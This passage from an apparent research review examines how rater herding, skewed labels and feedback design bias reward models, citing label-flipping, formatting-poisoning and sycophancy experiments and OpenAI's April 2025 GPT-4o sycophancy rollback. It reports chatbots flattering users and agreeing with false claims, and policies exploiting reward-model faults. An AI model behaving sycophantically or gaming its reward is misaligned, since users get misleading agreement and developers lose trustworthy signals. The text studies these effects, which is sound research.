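In *A large scale randomized controlled trial on herding in peer-review discussions*, Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues (2023) looked for herding among experts. At ICML 2020, a leading machine-learning conference, three or four reviewers usually scored each paper independently before discussing it online. The trial covered 1,544 borderline papers and 2,797 reviewers, who were not told that this was an experiment. For about half of the papers, chosen at random, the organisers asked the most favourable reviewer to open the discussion and later invited the least favourable one to contribute. For the rest, they reversed the order.

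The requests did change who spoke first. On a scale from 1 to 6, the reviewers who opened discussions had originally scored the papers 4.03 on average in the first group and 2.76 in the second. If the other reviewers had followed the first speaker, the first group of papers should have done better. Instead, Stelmakh and colleagues report that the conference accepted 21% of the first group and 25% of the second, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.12). The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from eight points in favour of the second group to one point in favour of the first. Any herding on the first speaker was therefore probably small, even allowing for the many discussions that someone other than the requested reviewer opened.

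*Effect of Positive vs Negative Reviewer-Led Discussion on Herding and Acceptance Rates* compared two orders of speaking, but every reviewer in both groups could read everyone else's review. Scores for the same paper moved closer together by about the same amount in both groups, with their standard deviation falling from roughly 1.1 points to 0.9. Reviewers seemed to influence each other, although the authors' replies to the reviews may also have brought the scores together. The trial did not measure what would have happened if reviewers had not seen the other reviews, so the researchers go too far when they conclude, in a summary of the trial, that peer review needs no specific measures against herding.

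Agreement of this kind isn't necessarily a sign of accuracy. Stelmakh and colleagues cite a study from 2000 in which pairs of doctors reviewed the quality of hospital care. Discussion increased agreement between the doctors in each pair, but not between different pairs.

### Does writing an opinion first protect people?

One explanation for the ICML result is that reviewers had already committed themselves in writing. Someone who has defended a low score in a detailed review may not be swayed by whoever speaks first. This is plausible because workers in Eickhoff's experiment stuck to a first guess even when it was baseless.

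Other evidence counts against it. In *Social Influence among Experts*, Teplitskiy, Ranu and colleagues recruited 277 faculty members at American medical schools to review 47 research proposals. After recording all their scores, the reviewers saw an invented range of scores, such as 2–5, that other reviewers had supposedly given. The range always lay entirely above or below the reviewer's own overall score. Reviewers changed their overall score in 47% of 393 reviews, nearly always towards the invented range and usually by one point on an eight-point scale. In 30 control reviews, where reviewers could revise their scores but saw no one else's, nobody made a change.

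These reviewers had already formed and recorded their own opinions, and 47% still changed their scores. They had no social reason to do so, because the process was anonymous and the other reviewers would never know whether they had changed a score. Describing the invented reviewers as life scientists or as data scientists made no difference. But the invented reviewers all disagreed in the same direction, so 47% is probably more than ordinary disagreement would produce.

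In *Testing for reviewer anchoring in peer review*, Liu, Jecmen and colleagues tested whether reviewers stick to their first scores. They asked 108 researchers to review a fake paper whose main result was an animated chart. One group saw the animation stuck on a frame that made the result look weak. After these reviewers submitted their scores, the experimenters blamed a technical fault, showed them the full animation and let them revise. Their first scores for the paper's evaluation were clearly lower than those of a group who saw the full chart from the start, but their revised scores were practically the same as that group's. The reviewers showed no sign of sticking to their first scores, though the study was fairly small, and a corrected chart is a better reason to change one's mind than a colleague's opinion.

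A better explanation for the ICML result is that the first comment mostly repeated what reviewers already knew, since they could read everyone's scores and arguments before the discussion opened. In the cascade models, order matters because people see earlier choices but not the reasons behind them. If this explanation is right, the trial gives little reason to think that a labelling screen showing only a vote count would not influence raters.

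It also fits a broader pattern. Boudreau's review of 52 published experiments on peer review, *Field Experiments in the Science of Science*, concludes that interventions often change what reviewers do without much affecting their judgements. Judgements change more with who reviews and what information the process draws attention to. The ICML organisers changed the order of speaking, while Teplitskiy and colleagues showed reviewers other people's scores next to their own.

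### Whose votes count, and in which direction

Some reviewers were easier to influence than others. In Teplitskiy and colleagues' experiment, women changed their scores about 13 percentage points more often than men, after the researchers allowed for seniority and confidence. The gap was widest in male-dominated fields. The most highly cited reviewers changed their scores 24 percentage points less often than everyone else. People who rarely change their scores have more influence on the final result, because others move towards them. If a few stubborn raters on a labelling team also share a taste for hedged answers, that taste would affect the final labels more than their share of the team would suggest.

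Reviewers may also be swayed more by lower scores than by higher ones. Those who had given a very high score lowered it 64% of the time after seeing lower scores, but those who had given a very low score raised it only 24% of the time after seeing higher ones. Teplitskiy and colleagues think this could favour cautious proposals, since one bad score is hard to undo. However, the reviewers had chosen those extreme scores themselves, so some of the gap may reflect differences between harsh and generous reviewers. Reviewers who had given middling scores were randomly shown either higher or lower ones, and the direction made no clear difference.

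Other experiments found the opposite. Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) ran a randomised field experiment on votes for online comments, which Teplitskiy and colleagues cite as a case where positive information had the stronger effect. High counts also influenced Eickhoff's workers more than low ones did. The sources give no tested explanation for the disagreement, and the tasks differ in too many ways for a comparison to settle it.

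Whether such an asymmetry matters for preference labels depends on their format. If raters score each answer alone and respond more to praise than to criticism, seeing others' scores would raise the average, most of all for answers that receive early praise. When raters compare two answers, a vote for one is a vote against the other, so a stronger response to praise is less likely to favour either one.

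### How much carries over to preference labels

No randomised experiment appears to have shown raters other people's votes on pairs of chatbot answers. Wu's experiment comes closest, but it misled raters about their own preferences by swapping their choices, and didn't tell them what other people preferred.

The size of the effect would depend on the raters and the task. Eickhoff's workers earned three cents a label and may have had little patience for long documents. Developers who screen and train their raters might see less copying. But Teplitskiy and colleagues' reviewers were experts who gained nothing by agreeing, and they still changed their scores. The effect would probably be stronger when developers check raters' agreement and when chatbot answers are close in quality, as discussed earlier.

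A larger difference is that all these experiments measured how votes on an item influenced judgments of that same item, not the general lessons that raters may pick up from a shared chat room. To test for those, researchers could show raters that colleagues had favoured hedged answers in 20 pairs, then have them judge new pairs without seeing any votes. If the preference carried over, a reward model could learn it as a general rule, even though no rater had copied a label.

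## Experiments that train models on skewed labels

Researchers can test how skewed labels affect a model by deliberately skewing the labels and then training on them. In most of these experiments, the researchers created the skew themselves rather than getting it from people. They reversed labels by computer, or added pairs in which the "better" answer always had a certain feature.

Several of these experiments do not compare a trained policy with its base policy, so they can show inheritance but not amplification.

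### Reversing labels at random

Wu, who had found that raters rarely object when a website swaps their choices, also measured how many wrong labels a reward model can tolerate. Wu reversed a random share of the labels, from 0% to 50%, in the Anthropic dataset of 160,800 answer pairs. Wu then trained reward models of two sizes on the result, with 86 million and 2 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), and tested each model on 8,552 pairs that kept their original labels.

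Accuracy is the share of test pairs in which the reward model gives the raters' chosen answer the higher score, and the margin is that answer's average lead. The smaller reward model's margin halved when about 16% of labels were wrong, and the larger model's halved at about 33%. Accuracy hardly changed. For the smaller model, it fell by 0.9 points with 10% of labels reversed and by 4.5 points with 30%, and it dropped to chance only at 50%.

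The Bradley-Terry formula predicts roughly this pattern. If a share *s* of the labels is reversed, an answer that raters choose with probability *p* wins with probability

$$p + s\,(1-2p)$$

When *s* is 30%, an answer that used to win 73% of comparisons wins 59%. Its lead shrinks from one point to 0.37 points, but it stays ahead, so a smaller lead doesn't make a reward model worse at ranking answers. For close pairs, the lead halves when *s* is 25%, which lies between Wu's two figures.

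With 10% of labels reversed, the smaller reward model lost only 0.9 points of accuracy but changed its preference in 11% of the test pairs. About 6% of pairs must therefore have gone from right to wrong and about 5% from wrong to right, and the change in accuracy reflects only the difference between the two. Retraining on the original labels with a different random start would probably have changed some of these preferences too.

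### Close calls and clear ones

Wu next used the pairs' margins to choose which 30% of the labels to reverse. Reversing the pairs with the smallest margins nearly destroyed the signal in both reward models, while reversing those with the largest margins left most of it intact. In the smaller model, the preference changed in 40% of test pairs after small-margin reversals, 23% after large-margin reversals and 20% after random reversals.

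Wu's explanation is that a reward model learns disproportionately from pairs of answers that are close in quality. The math of training partly supports this. Each pair changes the scores in proportion to the probability that the reward model still gives to the opposite of the label. That probability is 50% when the two scores are equal and about 5% when the answer labeled better leads by three points. Once the model has learned the obvious differences, most of its further learning comes from close pairs. If all their labels are backwards, it learns the reverse of the subtler preferences.

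But this can't be the full explanation. A clear pair with a reversed label is a large mistake that pulls on the model with a force of 95%, so it should do a lot of harm. And if raters had really been indifferent between the answers in the close pairs, their labels would have been split evenly, and reversing them would have changed nothing. The close pairs presumably contained real preferences that were hard for the reward model to detect. It is unclear why reversing the clear pairs did so little damage, and Wu did not test any explanation. The result appeared in both reward models but on only one dataset, so it needs repeating.

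If this result holds up, it is bad news for developers, because cues are most likely to change a rater's choice when the answers are close. But Wu reversed every label among the closest 30% of pairs, which is a much larger change than a guideline that shifts 5% of labels would make.

### Why noisy labels led to a preference for length

Reward models trained on noisier labels relied more on the length of an answer. The correlation between length and score was 0.16 with the original labels, 0.22 with 10% of them reversed and 0.29 with 30% reversed. The reversals did not favour long answers, but they weakened the evidence for every preference. A preference for length probably survives with less evidence than a preference for accuracy does, because length is easy for a network to detect.

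At 50% the labels contained no information at all, and yet the ranking of answers by score still had a correlation of 0.39 with their ranking by length. The network must have brought that tendency with it or stumbled into it during training, because the labels could not have taught it. (The 0.39 is a correlation between ranks and can't be compared with the 0.16. The ordinary correlation at 50% was 0.15, and the scores had shrunk almost to zero.)

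The reward models became biased towards certain kinds of answer even though the errors in their training labels were not. This suggests that random errors do not always cancel out.

Wu also used the reward models for best-of-N selection. A language model wrote 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, and each reward model selected the answer it scored highest from up to 64. The reward model trained on the original labels then scored the selected answers. When that same model also made the selections, the score rose by 0.335, which overstates the improvement because one model both chose and scored the answers. When a reward model trained with half the labels reversed made the selections, the score rose by almost nothing, so picking at random would have done as well.

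The faulty reward models' own scores kept rising as N grew, which Wu describes as an illusion of optimisation. This would happen with any scores, because the highest of 64 numbers tends to exceed the highest of four. A developer therefore can't use a reward model's own scores to check whether selection is working.

Wu's results are not amplification, because the experiments reversed labels at random or by difficulty, and neither method favours one kind of answer. The reward models learned noise from the labels, and using them to select answers became less useful. Wu did not report whether the selected answers were longer.

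### How few tilted labels it takes

A much smaller number of labels can shift a reward model if they all favour the same feature. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) studied bold text and lists. They took a public dataset labelled by GPT-4 and removed every pair that contained the formatting in question. Then they added a small number of pairs in which the preferred answer had the formatting and the rejected answer was the same text without it. They trained a reward model on each mixture and tested it on 200 pairs of answers that differed only in format. The table shows how often the formatted answer scored higher.

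| Added pairs, as a share of the data | Bold text | Lists |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

The dataset had at most 71,600 pairs, so 0.70% is at most about 500 pairs. Wu's reward models lost less than a point of accuracy after more than 16,000 reversals.

The set-up made the bias easy to learn. Every added pair favoured the formatting, whereas raters in the invented example chose the hedged answer only 55% of the time. The researchers also removed any pair that might have contradicted the new ones. In an ordinary dataset, where formatted answers lose fairly often, a few hundred extra pairs would presumably matter less. The experiment shows that a reward model can learn a bias from little evidence if that evidence is consistent, but it didn't test the effect of a mild preference among raters.

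### Do reward models exaggerate the tilt in their labels?

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) compared reward models with people on five features: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery of the user and vagueness. A language model rewrote answers to exaggerate one feature, then rewrote the results to remove it, so that both versions were the model's rewrites. Four reward models, all trained on one public collection of preference data, scored the pairs. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and the majority decided.

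On average, a feature's presence correlated at +0.36 with the reward model's preference and −0.12 with people's, so the reward model favoured features that people mildly disliked. The gap came from length, jargon and vagueness. Reward models favoured lists about as often as people did, and flattery slightly less often. They still disagreed with the human majority on about 41% of the flattery pairs, which is possible because two judges can favour flattery equally often but in different pairs.

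Bharadwaj and colleagues also examined 2,500 of the pairs used to train the reward models. When only one answer had a list, the labels favoured that answer 65.5% of the time. The trained reward models favoured it in 89.5% of the rewritten pairs. The researchers suggest that reward models may turn slight patterns in the data into stronger preferences, and these two figures look like an example.

However, a reward model that copied the labels perfectly would produce the same kind of jump. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a 65.5% preference corresponds to a lead of 0.64 points. If two answers differ only in that one has a list, a perfect copy would always score that one 0.64 points higher. It would therefore favour the list in 100% of such pairs, because the count ignores the size of the lead. People's own preference for lists in the rewritten pairs was also about as strong as the reward models'.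 This suggests that the reward models inherited the preference for lists from the labels rather than amplifying it.

The labels favoured the answer with more jargon 54.4% of the time, but people liked jargon much less when the researchers isolated it. In ordinary data, jargon often comes with expertise, and a label doesn't record which of the two the rater valued. The reward model may therefore have learned to score jargon highly when raters valued the content, which would be a bias the raters did not have.

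AI models used as judges favored flattering answers more than the reward models did, choosing them roughly 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. A developer who replaces raters with such judges could therefore introduce a bias toward flattery that the raters didn't have.

### From scores to behaviour

Zhang and colleagues then used their reward models to pick the best of several answers from the 8-billion-parameter chat version of Meta's Llama 3. When the reward model was biased towards both bold text and lists, the share of picked answers with bold text rose from 42.8% to 51.9% as the number of candidates grew, and the share with lists rose from 57.1% to 64.4%.

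They also retrained the policy with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reinforcement-learning stage. The policy wrote five answers to each prompt, the reward model ranked them, and the best and worst formed a pair. Formatting became more common whichever reward model ranked the answers, including the one trained without any added pairs. The increase was larger when the reward model had learned from pairs that favoured bold text.

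Training amplified the bias towards formatting. The trained policy used more formatting than the base policy, and the comparison with the unaltered reward model links part of the increase to the added labels. The comparison also shows that removing every formatted pair from the data did not stop the increase. The unaltered reward model had favoured bold text in 57.5% of 200 test pairs, barely more than chance would produce, but the policy still shifted towards bold text.

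Shapira and colleagues ran a similar test for sycophancy. In a typical prompt, the user asked whether muscle can turn into fat and added, "I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure." In others, the user challenged a correct answer that the chatbot had given. For each prompt, the researchers had a language model write 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. Three public reward models, all trained on human comparisons, scored the answers.

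On roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, the reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score than the corrections, and they favoured the corrections on the rest. The share of prompts where agreement scored higher was slightly larger when the user challenged an earlier answer, and it was similar for reward models with 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters.

The researchers then divided the prompts by the direction of this tilt and applied best-of-N to a different policy that was not instructed to agree or disagree. As N grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where the reward favoured agreement and fell on those where it favoured correction. The theorems predict this direction only for weak optimisation, so evidence that it holds in practice is useful. But the test was easy to pass, because the same reward model sorted the prompts and picked the answers.

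Selection amplified sycophancy on the prompts where the reward models favoured agreement. It is less clear whether raters were the cause, because Shapira and colleagues did not examine the labels used to train those models. The answers written to agree may also have sounded warmer or more confident, and the researchers did not control for length or tone. A few prompts had no false belief to correct, such as one that asked for the chatbot's favourite colour and suggested blue.

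They also found that a public model trained with reinforcement learning was more sycophantic than the version it started from. They had not trained that model with the reward models they measured, so the increase in sycophancy is consistent with their explanation but doesn't test it directly.

### Several rounds of training

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether a bias compounds over several rounds of training, starting from a policy that rarely used bold text. They trained it with the reward model that gave higher scores to both bold text and lists, using 60,000 prompts either all at once or in three rounds of 20,000. In the three-round version, the policy wrote new answers in each round and was penalised for moving away from the latest policy. They also tried PPO, the reinforcement-learning algorithm behind InstructGPT.

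| Policy | Answers with bold text | Answers with lists |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 0.4% | 27.0% |
| DPO, one round | 4.2% | 44.8% |
| DPO, three rounds | 26.9% | 55.6% |
| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% |

The number of rounds affected bias more than the amount of data did. After its first 20,000 prompts, the three-round policy was already about as biased as the policy trained on all 60,000 at once.

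The growth was still slower than the ideal formula implies. A rise from 0.37% to 4.2% multiplies the odds of bold text by about 12. Two more rounds with the same effect would have raised the rate to about 86%, but it reached only 26.9%. Two possible reasons are that real training takes a limited number of steps and that the reward model may not have favoured bold text equally in every kind of answer.

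Ordinary preference data can evidently increase formatting at least as much as deliberately skewed data. An earlier model had the same starting point, code and settings, but its reward model was trained on a larger set of public preference data, without the added pairs. After training, the earlier model used bold text in 41.5% of its answers.

The three-round policy's length-adjusted win rate on a standard helpfulness test also rose, from 10.2% to 33.1%. But a version of GPT-4 judged that test, and when Zhang and colleagues showed GPT-4 Turbo pairs of responses that differed only in bold text, it favoured the bold version 89.5% of the time, with ties counted as half. Some of the increase may therefore be due to formatting.

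The same reward model labelled the answers in every round, so this experiment tests repeated optimisation against a fixed bias. It can't show whether new labels would strengthen or correct that bias.

Wolf and colleagues did collect new labels in each round of the experiment described earlier, though from a larger reward model. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and the policies still exploited some faults in the learned reward after the fourth. Policies that continued from the previous round recovered poorly because their answers had become too uniform for further training to change much. Starting each round from a blend of the previous policy and its own starting point improved results steadily on average, but could not fix the runs that had gone most wrong.

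The stand-in did not have the kind of bias studied here, but the finding is relevant to such biases. If a developer discovers after two rounds that a guideline has skewed the labels, correcting the guideline and continuing to train the same policy may not restore the old behaviour. Restarting from the original policy looks safer, provided the skewed labels are no longer in the data.

New labels can also limit a trait's spread. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) ran five rounds in which a biased trait accompanied better answers. The trait spread in the early rounds, but relabelling had largely suppressed its growth by the fifth, with some loss of quality.

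In all three multi-round experiments, computer models supplied the labels for each new round, so the experiments could not test whether human raters might get used to hedged answers or grow tired of them. Wu lists this kind of rater drift as a question for future work, and no experiment seems to have had the same people label several rounds of answers while a policy trained on their choices.

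## Evidence from existing datasets and deployed systems

The experiments described so far controlled what raters saw or which labels a model learned from. Companies that label data for commercial products rarely publish such comparisons, so evidence about deployed systems comes from descriptions of raters' jobs, analyses of existing labels, and developers' explanations of models that misbehaved. This evidence can reveal a bias in real labels or a released model, but it seldom isolates the cause.

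### What companies disclose about raters' work

Ouyang and colleagues described the InstructGPT raters in unusual detail. They looked for contractors who agreed with the researchers about 75% of the time, a soft cutoff they applied both to identifying sensitive texts and to ranking answers. They revised the instructions as they worked out what they wanted to measure. They told raters to put helpfulness first when labelling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations.

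All 19 raters who answered a survey said the instructions were clear, though people can find an instruction clear and still interpret it differently. The screened raters were not unusually uniform in their judgments. They agreed with one another about 73% of the time, while a second group from the same suppliers, hired without the screening test, agreed 77% of the time. The two groups may have judged different answers, so we can't conclude that screening reduced agreement.

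*Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025), a survey of public documents for six families of models from five companies, reports that Anthropic took a different approach for the dataset it published in 2022. Anthropic recruited its most prolific workers from Mechanical Turk, did not select them for agreement, and mostly let them decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmless" meant. Raters in that position have less reason to guess what a supervisor thinks, but they may rely on assumptions they share instead.

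Later documents contain much less about how companies select and prepare raters. Chalkidis found nothing further from OpenAI on the subject. Anthropic's later documents say little more than that outside platforms recruit and manage the workers, and Google's reports on Gemini don't explain how the company trains or screens its raters.

Microsoft has described its checks on raters in more detail, though these raters label search results. Thomas, Kazai and colleagues (2022), in *The Crowd is Made of People*, report that raters for the Bing search engine read tens of pages of guidelines and examples and passed a qualifying test. Auditors then kept comparing the raters' scores with those of other raters and of specialists. On Microsoft's labelling platform, whoever runs a task can also bar raters whose agreement with colleagues, or with answers fixed in advance, falls below a set minimum. This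 shows that some commercial labelling makes access to work depend on agreement, but not how common the practice is for chatbot answers.

Several of these arrangements, including OpenAI's shared chat room and feedback on individual labels, expose raters to social signals. Checking raters' agreement can influence them even if they never see a colleague's label. Suppose a rater has no preference between a hedged and a plain answer but knows that 55% of colleagues choose the hedged one. Choosing at random would match a colleague half of the time, while always choosing the hedged answer would match 55% of the time. In the invented example, 90 of every 100 labels came from raters with no preference. If all of them reasoned this way, the hedged answer's share would rise from 55% to 100%. That is an extreme case, and nobody seems to have measured how often paid raters reason this way.

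### Tiredness, first impressions and the left side of the screen

Thomas and colleagues also examined how Bing's labels varied in ordinary use. Raters scored web pages for quality, and the table shows their scores converted to a 100-point scale.

| Influence | Change in score |
|---|---|
| Time of day | From 3.8 points below average to 2.7 above |
| Day of the week | From 1.0 point below average to 1.2 above |
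| Each further hour in a session | 1.1 points higher |
| Each earlier page seen from the same website | 0.5 points higher |

Raters gave their lowest scores between about 2am and 6am. This pattern remained after the statistical analysis accounted for differences between individual raters, which makes it less likely that harsher people were just working at night. Thomas and colleagues suggest mood and tiredness as causes but measured neither. Raters also worked faster as a session went on, and their scores varied less. Both changes are consistent with tiredness, although the researchers concede that the screen may have made good scores easier to click.

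The first label in a session influenced later ones. Raters who began with "perfect" used that label 47% more often than usual in the rest of the session, and those who began with "bad" used that label 9% more often. Anchoring on the first judgement is a more likely explanation than a run of good pages, because the platform mixed pages and search queries at random and the effect faded after about ten labels.

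These effects, like that of tweet order, should be weaker when raters compare two answers. Position on the screen is a more direct concern. Thomas and colleagues had experienced raters compare about 5,000 pairs of results pages, with each page shown equally often on the left and right. The page on the left gained about 2%. Among 1,000 novices, 32% preferred a page with a garish green background when it was on the left and 21% when it was on the right. Dsouza and Kovatchev found no such effect for chatbot answers, but they had only 720 pairs. If the interface places answers at random, a preference for the left mostly adds noise. It would become a shared bias if, say, the newest policy's answers always appeared on the left.

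The cause of a shift in ratings can be hard to identify afterwards. In April 2021, a daily quality score at Bing fell by nearly 1.5 points, when it normally moved by about 0.1. The drop came mainly from raters in a few countries and coincided with the start of a major religious festival. New labels brought the score back to normal. Fasting or disrupted routines could explain the drop, but the researchers couldn't interview the raters and say they will never know the cause.

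### Removing raters who contradict themselves

A rater's judgements can also vary from one item to the next for no obvious reason. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for such cases in two public datasets. In PRISM, people scored chatbots' answers. In PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful it would be to answer a prompt, from 0 to 100. One PRISM rater scored the same reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. A PluriHarms rater gave 100 to one request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to another with much the same meaning. Across three pairs of prompts the researchers considered equivalent, the same person's scores differed by more than 30 points 17% of the time.

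To study the consequences, Ghafouri and colleagues used a different measure. They sorted the PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated for each rater and theme

$$\text{inconsistency}=\frac{\text{variance of the rater's scores within the theme}}{\text{expected variance for a random set of the rater's scores}}$$

A value well below 1 means the rater gave similar scores to prompts on the same theme, while a value near 1 means the theme made no difference.

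The researchers report that removing highly inconsistent raters flipped the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and moved mean ratings by 13.2 points. Both figures should be interpreted cautiously. The 13.2 points are the difference between the mean ratings of the more consistent half of the raters, who saw more harm, and the less consistent half. If the halves are equal in size, removing the less consistent one raises the overall mean by only 6.6 points, half the difference.

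The 18.6% figure comes from simulated panels of five raters. The majority differed from that of panels drawn from all raters on 17 prompts when only the more consistent half could vote, and on 11 when only the less consistent half could. The 18.6% may combine these two counts, since their total, 28, is 18.6% of about 150 prompts. In that case, removing the less consistent raters changed the majority on about 11% of prompts.

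Removal can't prove that the new verdicts are better, because there is no independent standard for how harmful each prompt is. The measure also compares different prompts on the same theme, so a careful rater who gave a low score to a question about avoiding self-injury and a high score to a request for methods would look inconsistent. That rater would also have a lower average than one who scored everything about self-harm near 100.

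Carelessness could produce the same result even if raters aren't permissive. Random clicks average about 50, so if most prompts should be rated higher, careless raters will seem permissive. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that people who passed attention checks were also inconsistent, and that inconsistency varied with wording and content. They also propose consistency tests that would help distinguish these explanations.

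The results show that which raters remain on a panel can change its verdict. They are weaker evidence about shared bias from instructions, because the reactor example doesn't show whether a change of wording pushes many raters in the same direction. The researchers leave open whether removing inconsistent raters would improve a reward model.

### When guidelines leave something out

A missing instruction can also bias labels if raters fill the gap in the same way. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes a case from OpenAI in which raters ranked answers to prompts about self-harm. Some favoured answers that gave a US suicide hotline number, which would not have helped users in other regions. The paper uses this example to show how raters can fall back on personal biases when instructions are too vague.

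The people who ran the experiment observed that "some annotators" preferred answers with the US number, but "some" could mean two people or most of the team. Their explanation is an inference, since they don't compare these labels with ones made under clearer instructions. American raters may have recognised the number, or any phone number may have made an answer look more practical. The other answers may also have offered nothing better, in which case the ranking was reasonable and the problem was the choice of answers. A reward model trained on such labels could still learn to favour the US number for users everywhere.

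OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how the company steered the model by telling raters to reward refusals of certain kinds of request. After training, the model still sometimes behaved badly on prompts "where instructions to labelers were underspecified". OpenAI also rewrote some conflicting training data and added a second reward to overcome unwanted preferences in the reward model.

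OpenAI saw unwanted behaviour where the guidelines had gaps, and it knew that the reward model had undesirable preferences. It is less certain that the gaps caused the behaviour. Prompts that the guidelines did not cover may also have been rare in the training data or unusually hard to judge, and the reward model may have been wrong about answers unlike those raters had seen. To separate these explanations, OpenAI would have had to relabel the same prompts under fuller guidelines and train the model again.

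### What existing preference data reward

Outsiders can check published datasets for rater bias. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) took 15,000 pairs of answers from the helpfulness part of Anthropic's dataset. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more assertive or closer to the user's stated views. The researchers then fitted a logistic regression to predict from these features which answer raters chose. It correctly predicted 71.3% of choices in held-out pairs, about as many as a reward model with 52 billion parameters.

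With the other features equal, a single feature changed a response's chance of being chosen by up to about six percentage points, from 50% to 56%. That corresponds to a lead of 0.24 points, close to the 0.20 in the invented example. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of raters' choices, though not always the best. Raters also favored truthfulness.

This establishes a correlation in real labels but does not show that raters chose answers because those answers agreed with the user. GPT-4 assessed the features, and a quality it did not assess may explain part of the correlation. Users are also often right, and raters should then prefer the answer that agrees with the user.

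Sharma and colleagues then optimised answers against the reward model behind Claude 2, which Anthropic had trained partly on human preferences. Some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased. The researchers suggest this is because the reward model also rewarded other features, including some that compete with agreement.

Three years later, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin et al., 2026) took into account whether the user was right. An AI grader scored how far each answer agreed with the user and judged whether the user's claim was valid. The grader matched a human majority on 92% of 299 test items. The table shows how often the preferred answer agreed more with the user than the other answer did, minus how often it agreed less, in percentage points. Chatbot Arena is a website where users vote on models' answers, and Community Alignment collects judgements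 from people in five countries.

| User's claim | Anthropic | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claim | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested factual claim | +9.8 | +7.8 | +1.1 |
| Invalid claim about morals or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that raters' preference for agreement is weak and often appropriate, which counts against the simple view that people teach chatbots to flatter them. Their claim that the preference is often appropriate is more persuasive than their claim that it is weak. The overall gaps look small partly because the two answers were often equally agreeable. When they differed, raters chose the more agreeable one 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% of the time in the third. A 59% share corresponds to a lead of 0.36 points, which strong optimisation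 could turn into a large change in behaviour if quality did not outweigh it.

Even if raters choose appropriately, a reward model may learn to reward agreement itself when most users in the dataset are right, and the policy could then agree with users who are wrong. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise this possibility but did not train reward models on these datasets to test it.

They suspect that the datasets differ partly because of how people labelled them. A visitor to Chatbot Arena may vote for a personal favourite, while a Community Alignment rater may think more about values. Different instructions would produce this kind of effect, but the datasets also differ in their prompts, answers and raters. A clean test would have similar people compare the same pairs of answers under both sets of labelling conditions.

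### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In one prominent case, the feedback came from users rather than paid raters. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed too much emphasis on short-term feedback.

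Within days, OpenAI published a fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which described the update as a combination of several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

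A hypothetical example shows how this could happen even if people's preferences stayed the same. Suppose the main reward scores a flattering answer 0.3 points lower than a frank one, while the reward based on clicks scores it 0.5 points higher. If the main reward has 80% of the weight and the click reward has 20%, the flattering answer is 0.14 points behind overall. If the weights change to 60% and 40%, it is 0.02 points ahead, and training starts to favour it.

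OpenAI knew which changes it had made and could see that the new model was more sycophantic, but its explanation of the link was tentative. In what it called an early assessment, it wrote that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses" and had "likely" amplified the shift. It did not publish a comparison with the same update trained without that feedback, so outsiders can't tell how much the feedback contributed.

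Memory is a plausible alternative explanation. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a profile of the user directly before a question raised inappropriate agreement by about seven percentage points on average across 14 models, without further training. OpenAI had also seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. The fresher data may also have contributed, or the changes may have caused harm only in combination.

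Before release, OpenAI let a small number of users try the update, and they seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company had no release test for sycophancy and gave more weight to the users' reaction. That reaction was a poor test of whether the model had become too eager to please, because the new reward was also based partly on users' approval.

Ratings from thumb buttons also differ from the labels discussed so far, because users usually see a single answer and only some of them react. In this case, a bias in human feedback probably contributed to a change in a deployed chatbot, but no rater guideline was involved and no rater is known to have influenced another.

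### How secrecy limits the evidence

Outsiders cannot examine the guidelines, the labels and the resulting model together for any of these systems. Chalkidis found no published preference data from OpenAI's GPT series. Anthropic's public comparisons date from 2022, and much of the research described here relies on them. A bias in those labels may be weak evidence about the labels a company buys today under different instructions.

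Public datasets also tend to lack the details needed to trace a bias to its cause. Researchers would need to know which version of the guidelines applied to each label to study instruction cues, and who gave each label, when, and what that person had heard from colleagues to study social influence. Often they can't even check whether a person rates the same thing consistently. Ghafouri and colleagues chose PRISM and PluriHarms because people in more widely used datasets seldom rate the same thing twice.

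The known cases are not a representative sample of failures either. Mu and colleagues described the hotline problem while arguing for a method that needs fewer human labels. OpenAI explained the GPT-4o update after users had complained. The public record leaves out faults that a company fixed before release or that nobody noticed, so the short list of known cases is almost no help in estimating how common such biases are. Developers may also blame vague instructions or users' clicks when something else was at fault, and outsiders cannot check this without the data.

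## How to measure instruction effects, rater influence and drift

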